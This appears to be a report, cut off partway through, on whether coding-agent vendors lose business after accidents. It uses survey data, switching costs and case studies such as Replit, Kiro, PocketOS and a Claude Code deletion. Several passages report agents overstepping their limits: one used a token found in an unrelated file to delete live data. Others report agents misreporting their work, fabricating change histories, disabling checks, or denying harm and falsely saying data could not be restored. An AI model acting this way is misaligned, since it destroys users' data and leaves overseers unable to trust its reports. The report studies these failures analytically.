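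Gray Swan presents its tracker partly as a way for businesses to assess the risk of deploying a model, so some businesses presumably want better information about safety. This is weak evidence of demand, and it doesn't show how much capability or speed a business would give up, or how much more it would pay, for a lower accident rate.

Even buyers who put safety first may choose an agent for other reasons. They can look up its price, see how fast it is within minutes and judge its ability by giving it a few real tasks, but a difference in accident rates might not show up in a year of use. If two agents seem equally safe, these buyers will still choose the faster or cheaper one. Low sales of a safer agent could therefore mean that buyers don't value safety or that they can't recognize it, and better public tests would help only in the second case.

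### Which failures come to light

In the reputation condition, *d* is the chance that buyers discover skimping and blame the right seller. It varies greatly by type of failure and is probably highest when an agent deletes a live database, because the customer notices quickly and may complain in public. But other buyers hear about it only if the customer does complain. Al Hasan and Biswas caution that public issue trackers probably underrepresent corporate users and failures that companies resolve internally.

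Customers may not notice quieter failures, especially when the agent misreports its work. In 53 of the 547 GitHub cases, the agent fabricated evidence, such as a false history of code changes. In another case, an agent that had to fix a mismatch between data types disabled the checking code and left notes to finish the job later. When Wang and colleagues compared agents' final messages with what had happened, they found that Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful runs, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49.

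Some damage also takes a long time to appear. The developer whose agent chose an oversized database learned of the mistake from a bill six months later. A security hole might stay hidden longer, and by the time someone exploits it, the customer may no longer know whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

Blame is uncertain even when a failure becomes public. Incident reports seldom name the model version or include the instructions the agent received. Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of the 253 incident records they collected, usually because of a wrong number, date or model name. Two conflicted with their sources. In one, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and found human error.

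It is also hard to tell whether the model provider or the tool vendor is at fault for a failure. Al Hasan and Biswas examined 15 failures closely and traced nine to the model and six to the software around it. They call this result preliminary because public reports rarely include a full record of what the agent did. Most buyers have even less information than these researchers had.

These differences affect which safeguards are worth paying for. In the earlier example, the seller turned down any saving up to 2.7 because a failure had a 30% chance of being discovered and blamed on it. For a quieter failure with a 3% chance, the same seller would turn down savings only up to 0.27. Reputation therefore gives a vendor more reason to prevent dramatic deletions than to stop its agent from falsely reporting success. An agent that conceals its mistakes may even protect the vendor's reputation until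 customers find the damage.

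## How easily do customers switch coding agents?

Even when buyers learn of a failure and blame the right vendor, the vendor loses little unless those buyers leave. The share that leaves, *ℓ* in the reputation condition, depends partly on how hard it is to switch coding agents. Many developers switched during 2026, though large organizations switch more slowly. Capability and price seem to have been the developers' main reasons.

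### Which tools developers use

JetBrains' *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* covers more than 10,000 professional developers in January 2026. JetBrains then surveyed more than 15,000 between May and July. The table gives the share who used each tool at work:

| Tool | January 2026 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 18% | 39% |
| GitHub Copilot | 29% | 21% |
| Codex | 3% | 16% |
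| Cursor | 18% | 12% |
| JetBrains AI and Junie | 11% | 9% |
| Google Antigravity | 6% | 6% |

Copilot's share had also been 29% in mid-2025, so its whole decline came within about six months. Cursor lost a third of its share over the same period, and its steepest fall was in China, from 28% to 16%. About 90% of developers used AI at work in both surveys, so they weren't giving up on it.

JetBrains sells rival tools and products that combine agents from several vendors, so it benefits if people believe that developers can switch freely, though it also reports that its own share fell. A bigger problem is that the two surveys had different respondents, recruited in different ways, so small changes in share mean little. The surveys also can't show what any one developer did. For example, a developer who adds Codex but keeps Claude Code raises Codex's share without switching. Copilot and Cursor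 probably did lose existing users, because their shares fell while AI use held steady.

### Where companies spend their money

The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures' report on business use of AI, *2026* (2026), estimates spending on AI coding products at $34 billion a year. Claude Code and Codex receive $24 billion of this, about 70% (Rojas, 2026, *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*). Menlo based its estimates on a survey of nearly 400 American business decision-makers and its analysis of the market. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic and has an interest in showing Claude Code doing well, but JetBrains, a competitor of Anthropic, also finds Claude Code far ahead.

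A year earlier, the big AI labs' coding agents brought in about $1 billion, roughly a quarter of a much smaller market. Other vendors' share has since dropped from about three-quarters to 30%, but their revenue has nearly tripled, to $10 billion. The labs could have gained most of their lead from new spending, without many customers canceling anything.

a16z, another venture capital firm, found that GitHub Copilot still led in coding at large enterprises, and that 65% of enterprises preferred established suppliers when they had the option. This doesn't necessarily contradict Menlo's figures. A company can hold thousands of cheap Copilot licenses and spend far more on Claude Code.

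### What makes switching expensive

A switching cost is whatever a customer must spend or give up to move to a rival product. The economists Paul Klemperer and Joseph Farrell developed much of the theory. In their models, sellers offer low prices to win customers and raise them once leaving has become expensive. Existing customers will stay with a seller that charges more than its rivals as long as the difference is less than roughly the switching cost. By the same logic, they will stay with a seller that lets its product become less safe if they value the lost safety at less than the switching cost.

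Suppose switching agents would cost a company with 50 developers $50,000 in staff time and security reviews, and the company plans two years ahead. A rival agent that makes each developer $100 a month more productive would be worth $120,000 over those two years, so the company would switch. A rival that halves a 1% yearly chance of a $500,000 accident would be worth only $5,000, so the company would not. If an accident convinced the company that the yearly chance was 20%, halving it would be worth $100,000, and switching would make sense.

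Orosz (2026), in *Deepdive*, asked ten technology companies how they choose their tools. Ten companies can't represent the industry, but their accounts show what makes switching difficult. Switching is easy at the smallest companies. One startup with five engineers tries new tools for two weeks and keeps whatever the developers like. Half the team used Cursor and half used Claude Code, and six months later nearly everyone had moved to Claude Code.

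By contrast, a European software company with 150 engineers gave its developers Copilot, probably because it was already a Microsoft customer, and budgeted only for the $19 monthly subscription. When the developers asked for other tools, the legal and IT departments spent six months unable to agree on how to approve them. A senior engineer there was sure that some colleagues were paying for unapproved tools themselves, in which case Microsoft would lose users but still collect the license fees.

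At one company with 700 engineers, security approval is the biggest hurdle to adopting a coding agent, and the head of developer productivity complained that young vendors neglect compliance. Security reviews give vendors a commercial reason to complete their compliance paperwork, but a company might spend months on a review and still not know which agent is safer.

Customers also write instruction files that describe their coding rules to an agent, and they connect the agent to other software. An engineer at a 30-person startup likes Cursor's cloud agents because they work well with Slack and with Linear, a program for tracking tasks. The startup can take small changes from a request to the live product without anyone downloading the code. It would have to rebuild that process with another agent if it left Cursor.

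Rojas thinks habits and investments like these explain Claude Code's lead, since companies would rather extend a contract than retrain a team. That reluctance to switch may help Anthropic keep its customers, but it doesn't explain how Anthropic won them, because Copilot had the same advantages and still lost ground.

### What makes switching cheaper

Some customers avoid the problem by using several competing products at once, which is called multi-homing. The shares for May to July in the table, together with 7% for the open-source agent OpenCode, add up to 110%, so some developers must use more than one tool. JetBrains also found that 39% of developers used Claude Code but only 31% used it more than any other tool, so 8% used it but relied mainly on something else.

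Companies also spread their work across platforms for building AI agents, although these are a different product from coding agents. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports that 17 of the 45 companies using Anthropic's platform made it their main one, compared with 52 of the 75 using OpenAI's.

A customer that already has two coding agents can move work from one to the other the same day without canceling a contract. A count of customers wouldn't show the change, but the vendor that loses the work earns less if it charges by usage.

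Shared standards make it easier to try new coding tools. The Agent Client Protocol lets a code editor work with dozens of agents, so developers can change agents without changing editors. The 30-person startup's instruction files work with both Claude Code and Cursor, so it doesn't have to rewrite them. A customer that uses an open-source harness such as OpenCode can also keep its tools and working habits when it changes model providers.

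### Cursor's price increases

Cursor's 2026 contract renewals are a rough test of how easily customers leave a vendor. Cursor had moved most of its customers to usage-based billing the year before, and some then faced very large price increases. Constantin (2026) recounts several cases, first reported by The Information, in *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond*.

An IT consultancy had paid Cursor about $200,000 for 800 licenses. Cursor asked for about $1.5 million to renew them for the same usage, but accepted $250,000 after hard bargaining. The drug company Sanofi and the security company Druva faced prices about five times higher than the year before. Sanofi's chief digital officer, Emmanuel Frenehard, said the company might not renew, because Claude Code offered a better deal.

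The consultancy's case is the most informative because its outcome is known. Cursor cut its asking price by more than 80%, presumably because it believed the customer could leave. The consultancy accepted a 25% increase, so staying was worth at least a little more than it had been paying. It also expected to pay Anthropic at least $10 million in 2026, up from almost nothing in 2025, though some of that may be for work other than coding. Judged only by renewals, the consultancy would look like a loyal Cursor customer, even though most of its new spending was going elsewhere.

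The increases resemble those in Klemperer's and Farrell's models, where a cheap introductory price is followed by an expensive renewal. But Cursor pays other companies for many of the AI models it offers, and heavy use by agents may have made the old prices unsustainable. Either way, customers had cheaper options. Constantin reports that some firms cut their coding bills by as much as 97% with open-source harnesses.

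### Losing a model without leaving the tool

A customer can leave a harness, a model or both. Cursor's sale shows the difference. Fortune (2026) reported in June that SpaceX was buying Cursor for $60 billion to get a coding agent that could compete with Claude Code, Codex and Copilot. On August 28, after the sale, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor with models. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI proposed November 12 as the shutoff date and said it would not provide any future models before then.

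OpenAI said it couldn't be confident SpaceX would follow its terms of service, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts in the past. It also said it had a growing responsibility to ensure that customers used its more capable Astra model within those terms. The decision also helps OpenAI commercially. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) points out that it removes a leading alternative to Codex for people who want OpenAI's models.

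A Korean news site reported on October 24 that the shutoff was due on November 12 (송, 2026, *커서는 11월 12일 오픈AI 모델 끊기고, 코덱스는 월 20달러에 GPT-6.1 쓴다*). It is unclear whether the shutoff took effect on schedule. The JetBrains survey ended in July, so it can't show how customers responded.

Most of Cursor's users may not have needed to respond to OpenAI's withdrawal. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, said OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5% of user traffic. Cursor had also been offering Grok 4.5, built with SpaceX's AI division, since July, according to *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026).

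Customers who wanted to keep OpenAI's models could do so without leaving Cursor. OpenAI advised them to connect their own OpenAI account, go through another cloud provider or install Codex inside the Cursor editor. The first two options work only for Cursor's chat and agent features on the user's own computer, not for autocomplete, cloud agents or automations. An individual developer might barely notice these limits, but a company that had built its workflow on Cursor's cloud agents would have to switch models, rebuild the workflow or give it up.

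Anthropic still lets Cursor offer Claude. IDC suspects that this is partly because Anthropic needs SpaceX's computing capacity, some of which it leases (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). But when OpenAI tried to buy Windsurf, another coding tool, Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access to Claude. Disputes between vendors can therefore force customers to change models even if they are happy with the ones they have.

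Customers have also voluntarily shifted spending between model providers. Menlo estimates that Google's share of what businesses pay for direct access to models fell from 21% to 9% in a year, while Anthropic's rose from 40% to 55%. Google's revenue may still have grown, because the market expanded quickly.

### Does switching make a customer safer?

Someone who leaves Cursor for Claude Code after an accident may end up using the same Claude model as before. Switching could still help if Claude Code's harness is more cautious, since Qu and colleagues found that the harness can make the same model much safer. But a customer could just as easily switch to a more permissive harness, and price lists don't show how cautious a harness is.

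Changing the model inside the same tool might also affect risk. Cursor offers both Claude and Grok, and Grok 4.7 cheated far more often than Anthropic's best models in Gray Swan's tests. A Cursor user who replaced an OpenAI model with Grok could take on more risk. Wang and colleagues found much smaller differences between models when they re-ran known accidents, but they didn't test Grok.

Their results also suggest that a customer may do better to keep its current agent and put live passwords out of reach than to switch. Switching can temporarily add risk if the customer's old permission rules don't carry over or its staff don't yet know the new agent's defaults.

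### What it means when customers stay

Customers who stay with a vendor after its agent does serious damage might not care much about safety, or they might have no practical way to leave. The second explanation is weak for individual developers and small teams, who have switched tools within weeks or months for a better product. It is more plausible for a large company in the middle of a contract or a security review, though the consultancy's bargaining suggests that even such a company has some power at renewal.

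Lock-in can still be part of why customers stay with a vendor after an accident. In the earlier example, a switching cost of $50,000 didn't stop the company from moving to a more productive agent, but it outweighed a small reduction in risk. Other customers may stay because they can't tell whether a rival is safer, or because they have fixed the weakness in their own systems. Finding out whether a vendor lost business because of an accident would require following its large customers through at least one renewal and checking for work moved elsewhere as well as canceled contracts.

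## Did vendors lose business after their agents did damage?

None of the few well-known incidents clearly shows that a vendor lost business because its agent did damage, but the public figures on how the companies did afterward are too rough to rule it out. The vendors' fixes are better documented than any lost business. Nobody appears to have published a study that tracks whether customers renewed after an accident.

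### Replit, July 2025

Replit's agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building, nine days into his public experiment with the agent. Lemkin is an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for business-software companies. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and according to SaaStr he had given eleven warnings in capital letters. The database held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. The agent falsely told Lemkin that he couldn't restore it, and Fortune reports that he recovered the data manually.

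Lemkin's post blaming Replit drew almost 2.5 million views, according to *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (Athrappully, 2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted the blame. Two days after the post, he called the deletion unacceptable and said Replit had spent the weekend starting to separate test databases from live ones. He also promised a refund, an investigation, easier recovery and a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. SaaStr praised most of these changes but doubted that they would enforce a code freeze, which was what Lemkin had originally wanted.

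Lemkin wrote that he would never trust Replit again, but he was using it within four days of his post. SFist (2025) quotes him saying that he wasn't loyal to the company or even a fan, but that he knew the app. He had tried another leading product and thought rivals wouldn't be much better. He later said on SaaStr that he went on to build more than ten live applications with AI agents like Replit's. He isn't a typical customer, though, because few customers have an audience that vendors want to reach so much. Replit's chief executive and other leaders attended his 2026 conference (SaaStr, 2026).

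Replit's sales kept rising. The table shows its annualized revenue, roughly one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Masad gave the June figure, according to TechCrunch's *Replit hits $3B valuation on $150 million annualized revenue*, and Replit (2025) announced the September figure. The other figures are estimates from Asplund's *Replit passes $500M/year* (2026) or follow from the growth rate given there.

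| Date | Annualized revenue | Average monthly growth since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $16 million | |
| June 2025 | $100 million | 36%, or $14 million |
| September 2025 | $150 million | 15%, or $17 million |
| End of 2025 | $300 million | 20%, or $41 million |
| April 2026 | $525 million | 15%, or $56 million |

These figures can support opposite conclusions. Replit's percentage growth fell by more than half around the time of the accident, which could suggest that the accident hurt its business. But Replit added more dollars each month than before, and percentage growth usually slows as a company gets larger. Replit also launched a new autonomous agent in September, which might have hidden a loss of business.

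Investors valued Replit at $3 billion in September 2025 and at $9 billion the following March, according to SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Replit closes $400M round at $9B valuation* (2026). Each valuation was about 20 times Replit's annualized revenue at the time. Both came after the accident, so they don't show whether investors would have paid more without it.

### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

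In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to a Financial Times report summarized by The Decoder, and the resulting interruption lasted 13 hours. It affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions.

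The Financial Times broke the story in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. Until then, customers who noticed the interruption had little chance of learning that an agent was involved. Amazon confirmed the outage to Reuters but disputed the cause. It blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role that gave too much access, and argued that any developer tool could have caused the same problem. It said no customers had asked about the interruption. Amazon nevertheless began requiring peer review for access to live systems.

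The newspaper also reported a second incident, involving another Amazon coding tool. Amazon called the claim that this incident had affected AWS "entirely false". According to a later Financial Times article, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Amazon said the second incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service.

Any effect on Kiro's sales would be hard to see from outside, because AWS earns around 60% of Amazon's operating profit and sells hundreds of other services. Amazon did care about the publicity. GeekWire called its rebuttal unusual and noted that the story had spent seven hours at the top of Techmeme, a technology news aggregator. This fits Klein and Leffler's argument that a company with many products has more to lose from one failure. But concern for its reputation can lead a company to dispute the blame as well as to make its product safer,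 and Amazon did both.

### PocketOS, April 2026

On April 24, 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task for PocketOS in a staging environment, a test version of the software. When its credentials didn't work, it guessed that deleting a storage volume would fix the problem and affect only the test version. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send the delete command to Railway. Within nine seconds, the command had deleted the live database and the backups on the same volume.

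Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that car-rental companies lost reservations and that some couldn't find records for customers arriving to pick up cars. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a 30-hour outage. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old backup, and its founder, Jer Crane, spent a day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway took two days to recover the data.

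People disagreed widely about who was at fault:

- Crane, posting as lifeof_jer, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, alleged systemic failures at two heavily marketed vendors. He blamed Railway more than Cursor, because Railway deleted live data without asking for confirmation and kept the backups in the same place. He also cited earlier reports of Cursor's agent ignoring users' rules.
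- Many readers blamed Crane. The French technology site Numerama summed up the reaction in its headline for Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, which translates as "It's entirely this guy's fault".
- Some news coverage put the AI model first. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, introduced the culprit as a system powered by Anthropic's Claude Opus. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* names Claude and Cursor but leaves out Railway.

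If a quarter of potential buyers blame each of the four parties, each vendor faces only a quarter of the penalty it would face if all of them blamed it.

Railway made the clearest changes. Within days, it extended its 48-hour deletion delay to cover deletions made through its API, and it also delayed the deletion of backups. Crane's token had given the agent access to his whole account, and Abdelwahab acknowledged that Railway's setup process hadn't made the narrower options obvious. Railway promised to review that process. When the data was recovered, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the accident. Although Crane had blamed Railway most, he wrote that he had always loved its tools and wanted to help improve them.

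In the following months, Cursor's share of developers was a third lower than in January. This is weak evidence that customers punished Cursor for the damage, because they also faced steep price increases in 2026, and those who explained their plans to reporters talked about cost. Claude Code's share more than doubled over the same period, even though the agent that deleted the database ran on an Anthropic model. The simpler explanation for this pattern is price and capability, although buyers may have blamed Cursor's harness and trusted Anthropic's.

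### Claude Code, September 2026

A developer asked Claude Code to copy some files, repair the copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair tasks went smoothly. The last involved rebuilding a test environment containing 614 Windows folders that were really pointers to the developer's working files. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the agent followed these pointers while cleaning up. It deleted about 55,550 files, including 48,218 live ones, when it should have deleted only about 7,300.

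The deletion took 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. It also destroyed much of the project's version history, which the developer could otherwise have used to recover the files. The failure resembles the only situation in Wang and colleagues' tests where both Codex and Claude Code did harm, which was when the agents mistook placeholders for ordinary files.

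The developer's Reddit post, since deleted, received more than 1,400 replies in five days. A bot that summarizes the forum's discussions wrote that the community blamed the developer for neglecting basic practices. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* also reports criticism of the lack of remote backups. The forum is for Claude users, who may be more forgiving of Anthropic than other buyers would be.

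There is little evidence of whether the accident affected sales. SC Media UK's account mentions no response from Anthropic, and the JetBrains survey had ended two months earlier. If most readers blamed the developer, the accident probably lost Anthropic very little business. Readers who did so were right that backups would have limited the damage, but Anthropic could also have limited it by making the agent check where a folder leads before deleting its contents.

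### How growth can hide a loss

The whole market was growing quickly during these events. According to Cognition (2026), which sells the coding agent Devin, its annualized revenue passed $1 billion in September 2026, less than two years after Devin became generally available. Because the market was growing so fast, a vendor's rising sales mean little unless they are compared with its rivals' sales.

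Replit's rival Lovable offers a rough comparison. Asplund's figures imply that Lovable's annualized revenue grew about 36-fold during 2025, to $250 million, while Replit's grew about 19-fold. Stan (2026) reports in *Lovable* that the company reached $500 million by June 2026, which implies growth of around 15% a month in early 2026, about the same as Replit's. One could conclude that Replit fell behind Lovable in 2025, the year of its accident, and then kept pace.

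Comparing Replit's growth with Lovable's is weak evidence of whether the accident lost Replit business. Lovable started 2025 with less than half of Replit's revenue, and small companies can multiply their sales more easily. Annual figures also combine the months before and after the accident. And the accident may have hurt Lovable's reputation too, since SaaStr warned that Lovable, Cursor and similar products had the same basic problems. If it scared customers away from all of them, the comparison would understate Replit's loss.

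### A study that could settle it

With better data, researchers could settle the question by comparing the affected vendor with similar vendors that had no accident, both before and after the event. This is called a difference-in-differences design. Suppose 4% of the affected vendor's customers canceled in the month before the accident and 6% in the month after, while cancellations at similar vendors rose from 4% to 5%. The market-wide rise would explain one percentage point of the affected vendor's two-point increase, and the accident would explain the other.

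Researchers could then estimate the reputational penalty, *R*. If the vendor has 100,000 customers and the extra cancellations continue for three months, it loses about 3,000 of them. If it also attracts 2,000 fewer new customers than expected in each of those months, it misses out on another 6,000. At $200 of future profit per customer, the penalty is $1.8 million. A safeguard that lowers the chance of such an accident from 10% to 4% would be worth $108,000 to the vendor, not counting any customers it gains by being safer.

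The study would need about 14,000 customers of the affected vendor, and as many customers of its rivals, in each month to have an 80% chance of detecting that one-point difference in cancellations at the usual standard of statistical significance. Interviews with a few companies can't reveal an effect this small. Vendors have the necessary records but little reason to publish them. Companies that process business payments might be a better source, because they can see what thousands of firms pay each vendor.

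The researchers should check that the vendors' cancellation rates moved together for several months before the accident. They should also avoid periods when one vendor changed its prices or released a major product. Cursor in the spring of 2026 would be a poor subject for this reason.

An accident can also affect the comparison group. If it made customers afraid of all coding agents, cancellations would rise everywhere and hide part of the affected vendor's loss. If customers moved to a rival, the rival's gain would make that loss look larger than it was. Adding a second comparison group, such as vendors of accounting software, would help researchers detect both problems.

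Comparing customers of a single vendor would avoid some of these difficulties. Replit customers with live databases faced more risk than those who only built prototypes, so they should have left at a higher rate if the accident was the reason. For larger companies, researchers could compare customers whose annual contracts expired a few weeks after an accident with those whose contracts expired a few weeks before it. Only the first group could consider the accident when deciding whether to renew. The two groups should otherwise be similar, so a lower renewal rate in the first would suggest that the accident drove customers away. Researchers would need to measure usage as well as cancellations.

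Finally, the study should include many accidents, both obscure and famous. If vendors lose much more business when equally serious accidents become famous, then publicity determines the penalty. The "care pays" hypothesis also requires that careless vendors lose more than careful vendors that were unlucky. If both lost the same amount, the study would show that buyers react to accidents, but not that they reward safety investment.

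### Complaint and quick repair

A vendor might lose few customers because it responds to complaints quickly. Lemkin and Crane both complained in public, saw repairs within days and kept working with the company they had criticized. In Hirschman's terms, they used voice instead of exit. If this is typical, small losses after accidents would partly be a sign that market pressure works, since the threat of lost sales could give vendors a reason to respond.

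Railway's handling of an earlier complaint suggests that publicity matters a lot. On April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer lost a storage volume and asked on Railway's support forum whether anyone could recover it. An employee replied in the thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that deletions through the programming interface were immediate and permanent, and quoted the documentation. Railway's web dashboard already delayed deletions, so the company knew how to prevent the problem, but it extended the delay to the programming interface only after Crane's post had spread widely.

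The second accident may have persuaded Railway that the first wasn't a fluke, or the company may already have been working on a change. Still, the most obvious difference between the two complaints is the size of the audience. Customers without a large following may therefore have little influence, although they benefit when someone else's complaint leads to a repair. After the PocketOS deletion, other Railway customers also asked for access tokens with narrower permissions in a forum thread started by sungkhum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, and one described adding an extra layer of backups.

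Vendors also tend to respond to public complaints with the repairs that burden them least. Delaying a deletion uses some of a cloud host's storage but hardly inconveniences anyone. Training a model to stop and ask more often, or preventing an agent from using credentials it happens to find, would make the agent less convenient every day. Railway even used the occasion of its repairs to encourage customers to try its own agent. These cases are therefore weak evidence of whether customers can push vendors into safety investments that make their products less convenient.

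When the public blames the user, as in the Claude Code case, complaints put even less pressure on the vendor. The pressure also comes only after the damage is done. Lemkin and Crane got their data back, but the Claude Code user permanently lost much of the project's history.

### Did the repairs prevent repeats?

Replit's main fix probably prevents a repeat of the accident that prompted it. Replit now normally creates the separate live database when customers publish an app, so they don't have to set it up. In Wang and colleagues' tests, models almost never caused the reported harm once the researchers had removed hazards of this kind.

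But one vendor's fix doesn't protect another vendor's customers. Nine months after Replit's accident, PocketOS lost its database through a similar weakness, which let an agent working on a test version reach live data. This kind of weakness was publicly known by then, yet neither Cursor's harness nor Railway's interface stopped the deletion. Railway's fix makes deletions easier to undo, but an access token with broad permissions would still let an agent reach the wrong system.

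Anthropic's models have also deleted users' data in several other ways:

- Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes how Alexey Grigorev lost two and a half years of website records while moving a site to AWS. The outlet blamed improper supervision, and Claude had advised against part of the plan. The story had what the outlet called a happy ending "of sorts".
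- Claude Opus 5, a newer model than the one in the PocketOS case, mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*.
- Another developer lost a 700-gigabyte home directory while testing safeguards against deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that an automatic switch to an older model, which Anthropic uses as a safety measure, may have contributed.

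The last two accidents and the loss of 48,000 files had different technical causes, so a narrow fix for one wouldn't have prevented the others. But in all three, the agent deleted files without first identifying them. A general safeguard, such as keeping deleted files in a recovery folder for two days, would have limited the damage in each case.

These accidents could have recurred even if Anthropic's agents had become safer, because far more people were using them. Vendors could measure the accident rate per task directly by running the same risky tasks many times before and after a repair. Wang and colleagues' public tests make this fairly cheap, and adding new variations would show whether a repair prevents similar accidents or only the one that made the news.

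## What happened to other software companies after security failures and outages?

Software companies have been selling faulty and insecure products for decades. Many are publicly traded and publish quarterly results, so outsiders can see more of what a failure cost them than they can for Replit or Cursor. Share prices usually fell a little after a failure, and where companies published renewal figures, most customers stayed.

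### How an event study works

An event study measures how far a company's share price departs from its expected path around an announcement. Researchers first use several months of earlier prices to estimate how the share normally moves with the market. If *r* is the share's return on a given day and *m* is the market's, they fit the line

*r* = *α* + *βm*,

where *α* is the share's usual daily drift and *β* is how strongly it follows the market. The abnormal return on a day near the announcement is the actual return minus the predicted one, *r* − (*α* + *βm*). Adding up the abnormal returns for the days around the announcement gives the cumulative abnormal return.

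Suppose *α* is 0 and *β* is 1.2. The day before an announcement, the market rises 0.5% and the company's share price rises 0.4%. On the day itself, the market falls 1% and the share price falls 5%. The next day, the market rises 1% and the share price rises 1.7%. The abnormal returns are −0.2%, −3.8% and +0.5%, for a total of −3.5%. If the company was worth $10 billion, its owners lost about $350 million.

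One event is weak evidence because share prices move for other reasons too. If those reasons typically move a share by 2% a day, they move it by about 3.5% over three days, as much as the loss in the example. Averaging 100 separate events reduces this noise to about 0.35%, so researchers can detect an average loss of 1%.

The method has other limits. It measures what investors expect, which includes fines and lawsuits as well as lost customers. It also misses any penalty that investors had already allowed for. If they thought there was a 30% chance of an accident that would cost a company $100 million, the share price already reflected $30 million of the loss, and the accident would lower the company's value by only $70 million. The method works only for listed companies, and a small product hardly affects a large company's share price. A $1 billion loss would move the shares of a $2 trillion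 company by 0.05%, which is too little to detect, so an event study of Amazon's Kiro accident would be almost useless.

### Faulty products and breached companies

Most event studies of security failures look at companies that hackers broke into, such as the retailer Target, which lost the personal data of 70 million customers in 2013. Target resembles PocketOS, the customer that suffered the damage, while a vendor like Cursor is more like the companies whose software Target ran.

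Telang and Wattal (2007) studied 147 announcements of security flaws in the products of 18 listed software companies between 1999 and 2004. On average, the company's shares fell about 0.6% on the day of the announcement, a loss of $860 million in market value. This implies an average company value of about $140 billion, so the dollar amount mostly reflects giants such as Microsoft.

Shares fell further when the flaw was severe or when the vendor had no fix ready. The smaller losses for vendors with a fix offer some support for the "care pays" hypothesis. But a flaw without a fix is also more dangerous to customers, so investors may have been reacting to the danger and not to the vendor's carelessness. Many of the announcements also concerned flaws that nobody had yet exploited, and vendors might lose more when a flaw has caused actual harm.

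Studies disagree about how much breached companies lose. Cavusoglu and colleagues (2004) found that 66 breaches between 1996 and 2001 cost the companies an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days, while companies that sold security products gained 1.4%. Kannan, Rees and Sridhar (2007), in *Market Reactions to Information Security Breach Announcements*, found no significant loss, even when they looked separately at different types of breach and company.

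The most detailed study, *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021), measured share prices around 165 attacks on American companies between 2005 and 2017 in which hackers took personal information. Over three days, the average abnormal return was −0.8%. It was −1.1% when the hackers took financial information, such as card numbers, and close to zero when they didn't. Thefts of personal information are easier to study than most failures because breach-notification laws bring many of them to light.

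Kamiya and colleagues also compared the companies that lost financial information with similar companies that hackers hadn't attacked, from three years before the attack to three years after. Sales growth at the attacked companies fell by about 3 percentage points relative to the others, mainly among large companies and retailers, although the estimate is imprecise. Nobody has yet published this kind of comparison for coding agents.

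They attribute most of the lost market value to reputation. In 75 attacks after which share prices fell, companies lost a total of $104 billion, and known costs such as repairs and legal penalties came to only about 1% of that. This probably overstates the reputational penalty, because the total leaves out every attack after which the price rose, and random movements alone would make roughly half of all prices fall. Direct costs were also known for only 21 of the 75 attacks, and the calculation treats the missing costs as zero.

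The same study found that companies whose boards had given more attention to risk management before the attack lost less value, which suggests that investors distinguish bad luck from neglect, at least a little. But shares in the attacked companies' competitors also fell, by about 0.4% over three days. If investors were right, a careful company can't count on gaining from a careless rival's failure, because an attack may make people worry about the whole industry.

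More recent evidence is just as mixed. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures* (Block, 2025) studied 54 incidents that companies had reported to the American stock-market regulator as important to investors. The companies' shares fell by an average of 3.1% over seven days, and technology companies did no worse than others. *SIG 001 Cybersecurity Research Brief*, an attempt to replicate this result with 3,290 events, found an average loss of only 0.3%. Software selected those events from company filings, so they may include many minor incidents that lowered the average. The brief also notes that Block's result depended heavily on 24 small companies, where one collapse could greatly change the average.

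### CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike's failure in July 2024 is the closest match to a coding-agent accident, because the product did the damage without an attacker. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software with deep access to customers' computers. On July 19, it sent out a faulty update that had passed an automatic check. The update crashed Windows computers that downloaded it over the next 78 minutes, about 8.5 million of them according to SP-Edge's *How a glitched CrowdStrike update caused the blue screen Friday*. The outage disrupted airlines, banks and broadcasters. Cyware's *CrowdStrike Disruption Direct Losses to Reach $5.4B for Fortune 500, Study Finds* (2024) reports an estimate by the insurance company Parametrix that the outage would cost Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft at least $5.4 billion in direct losses.

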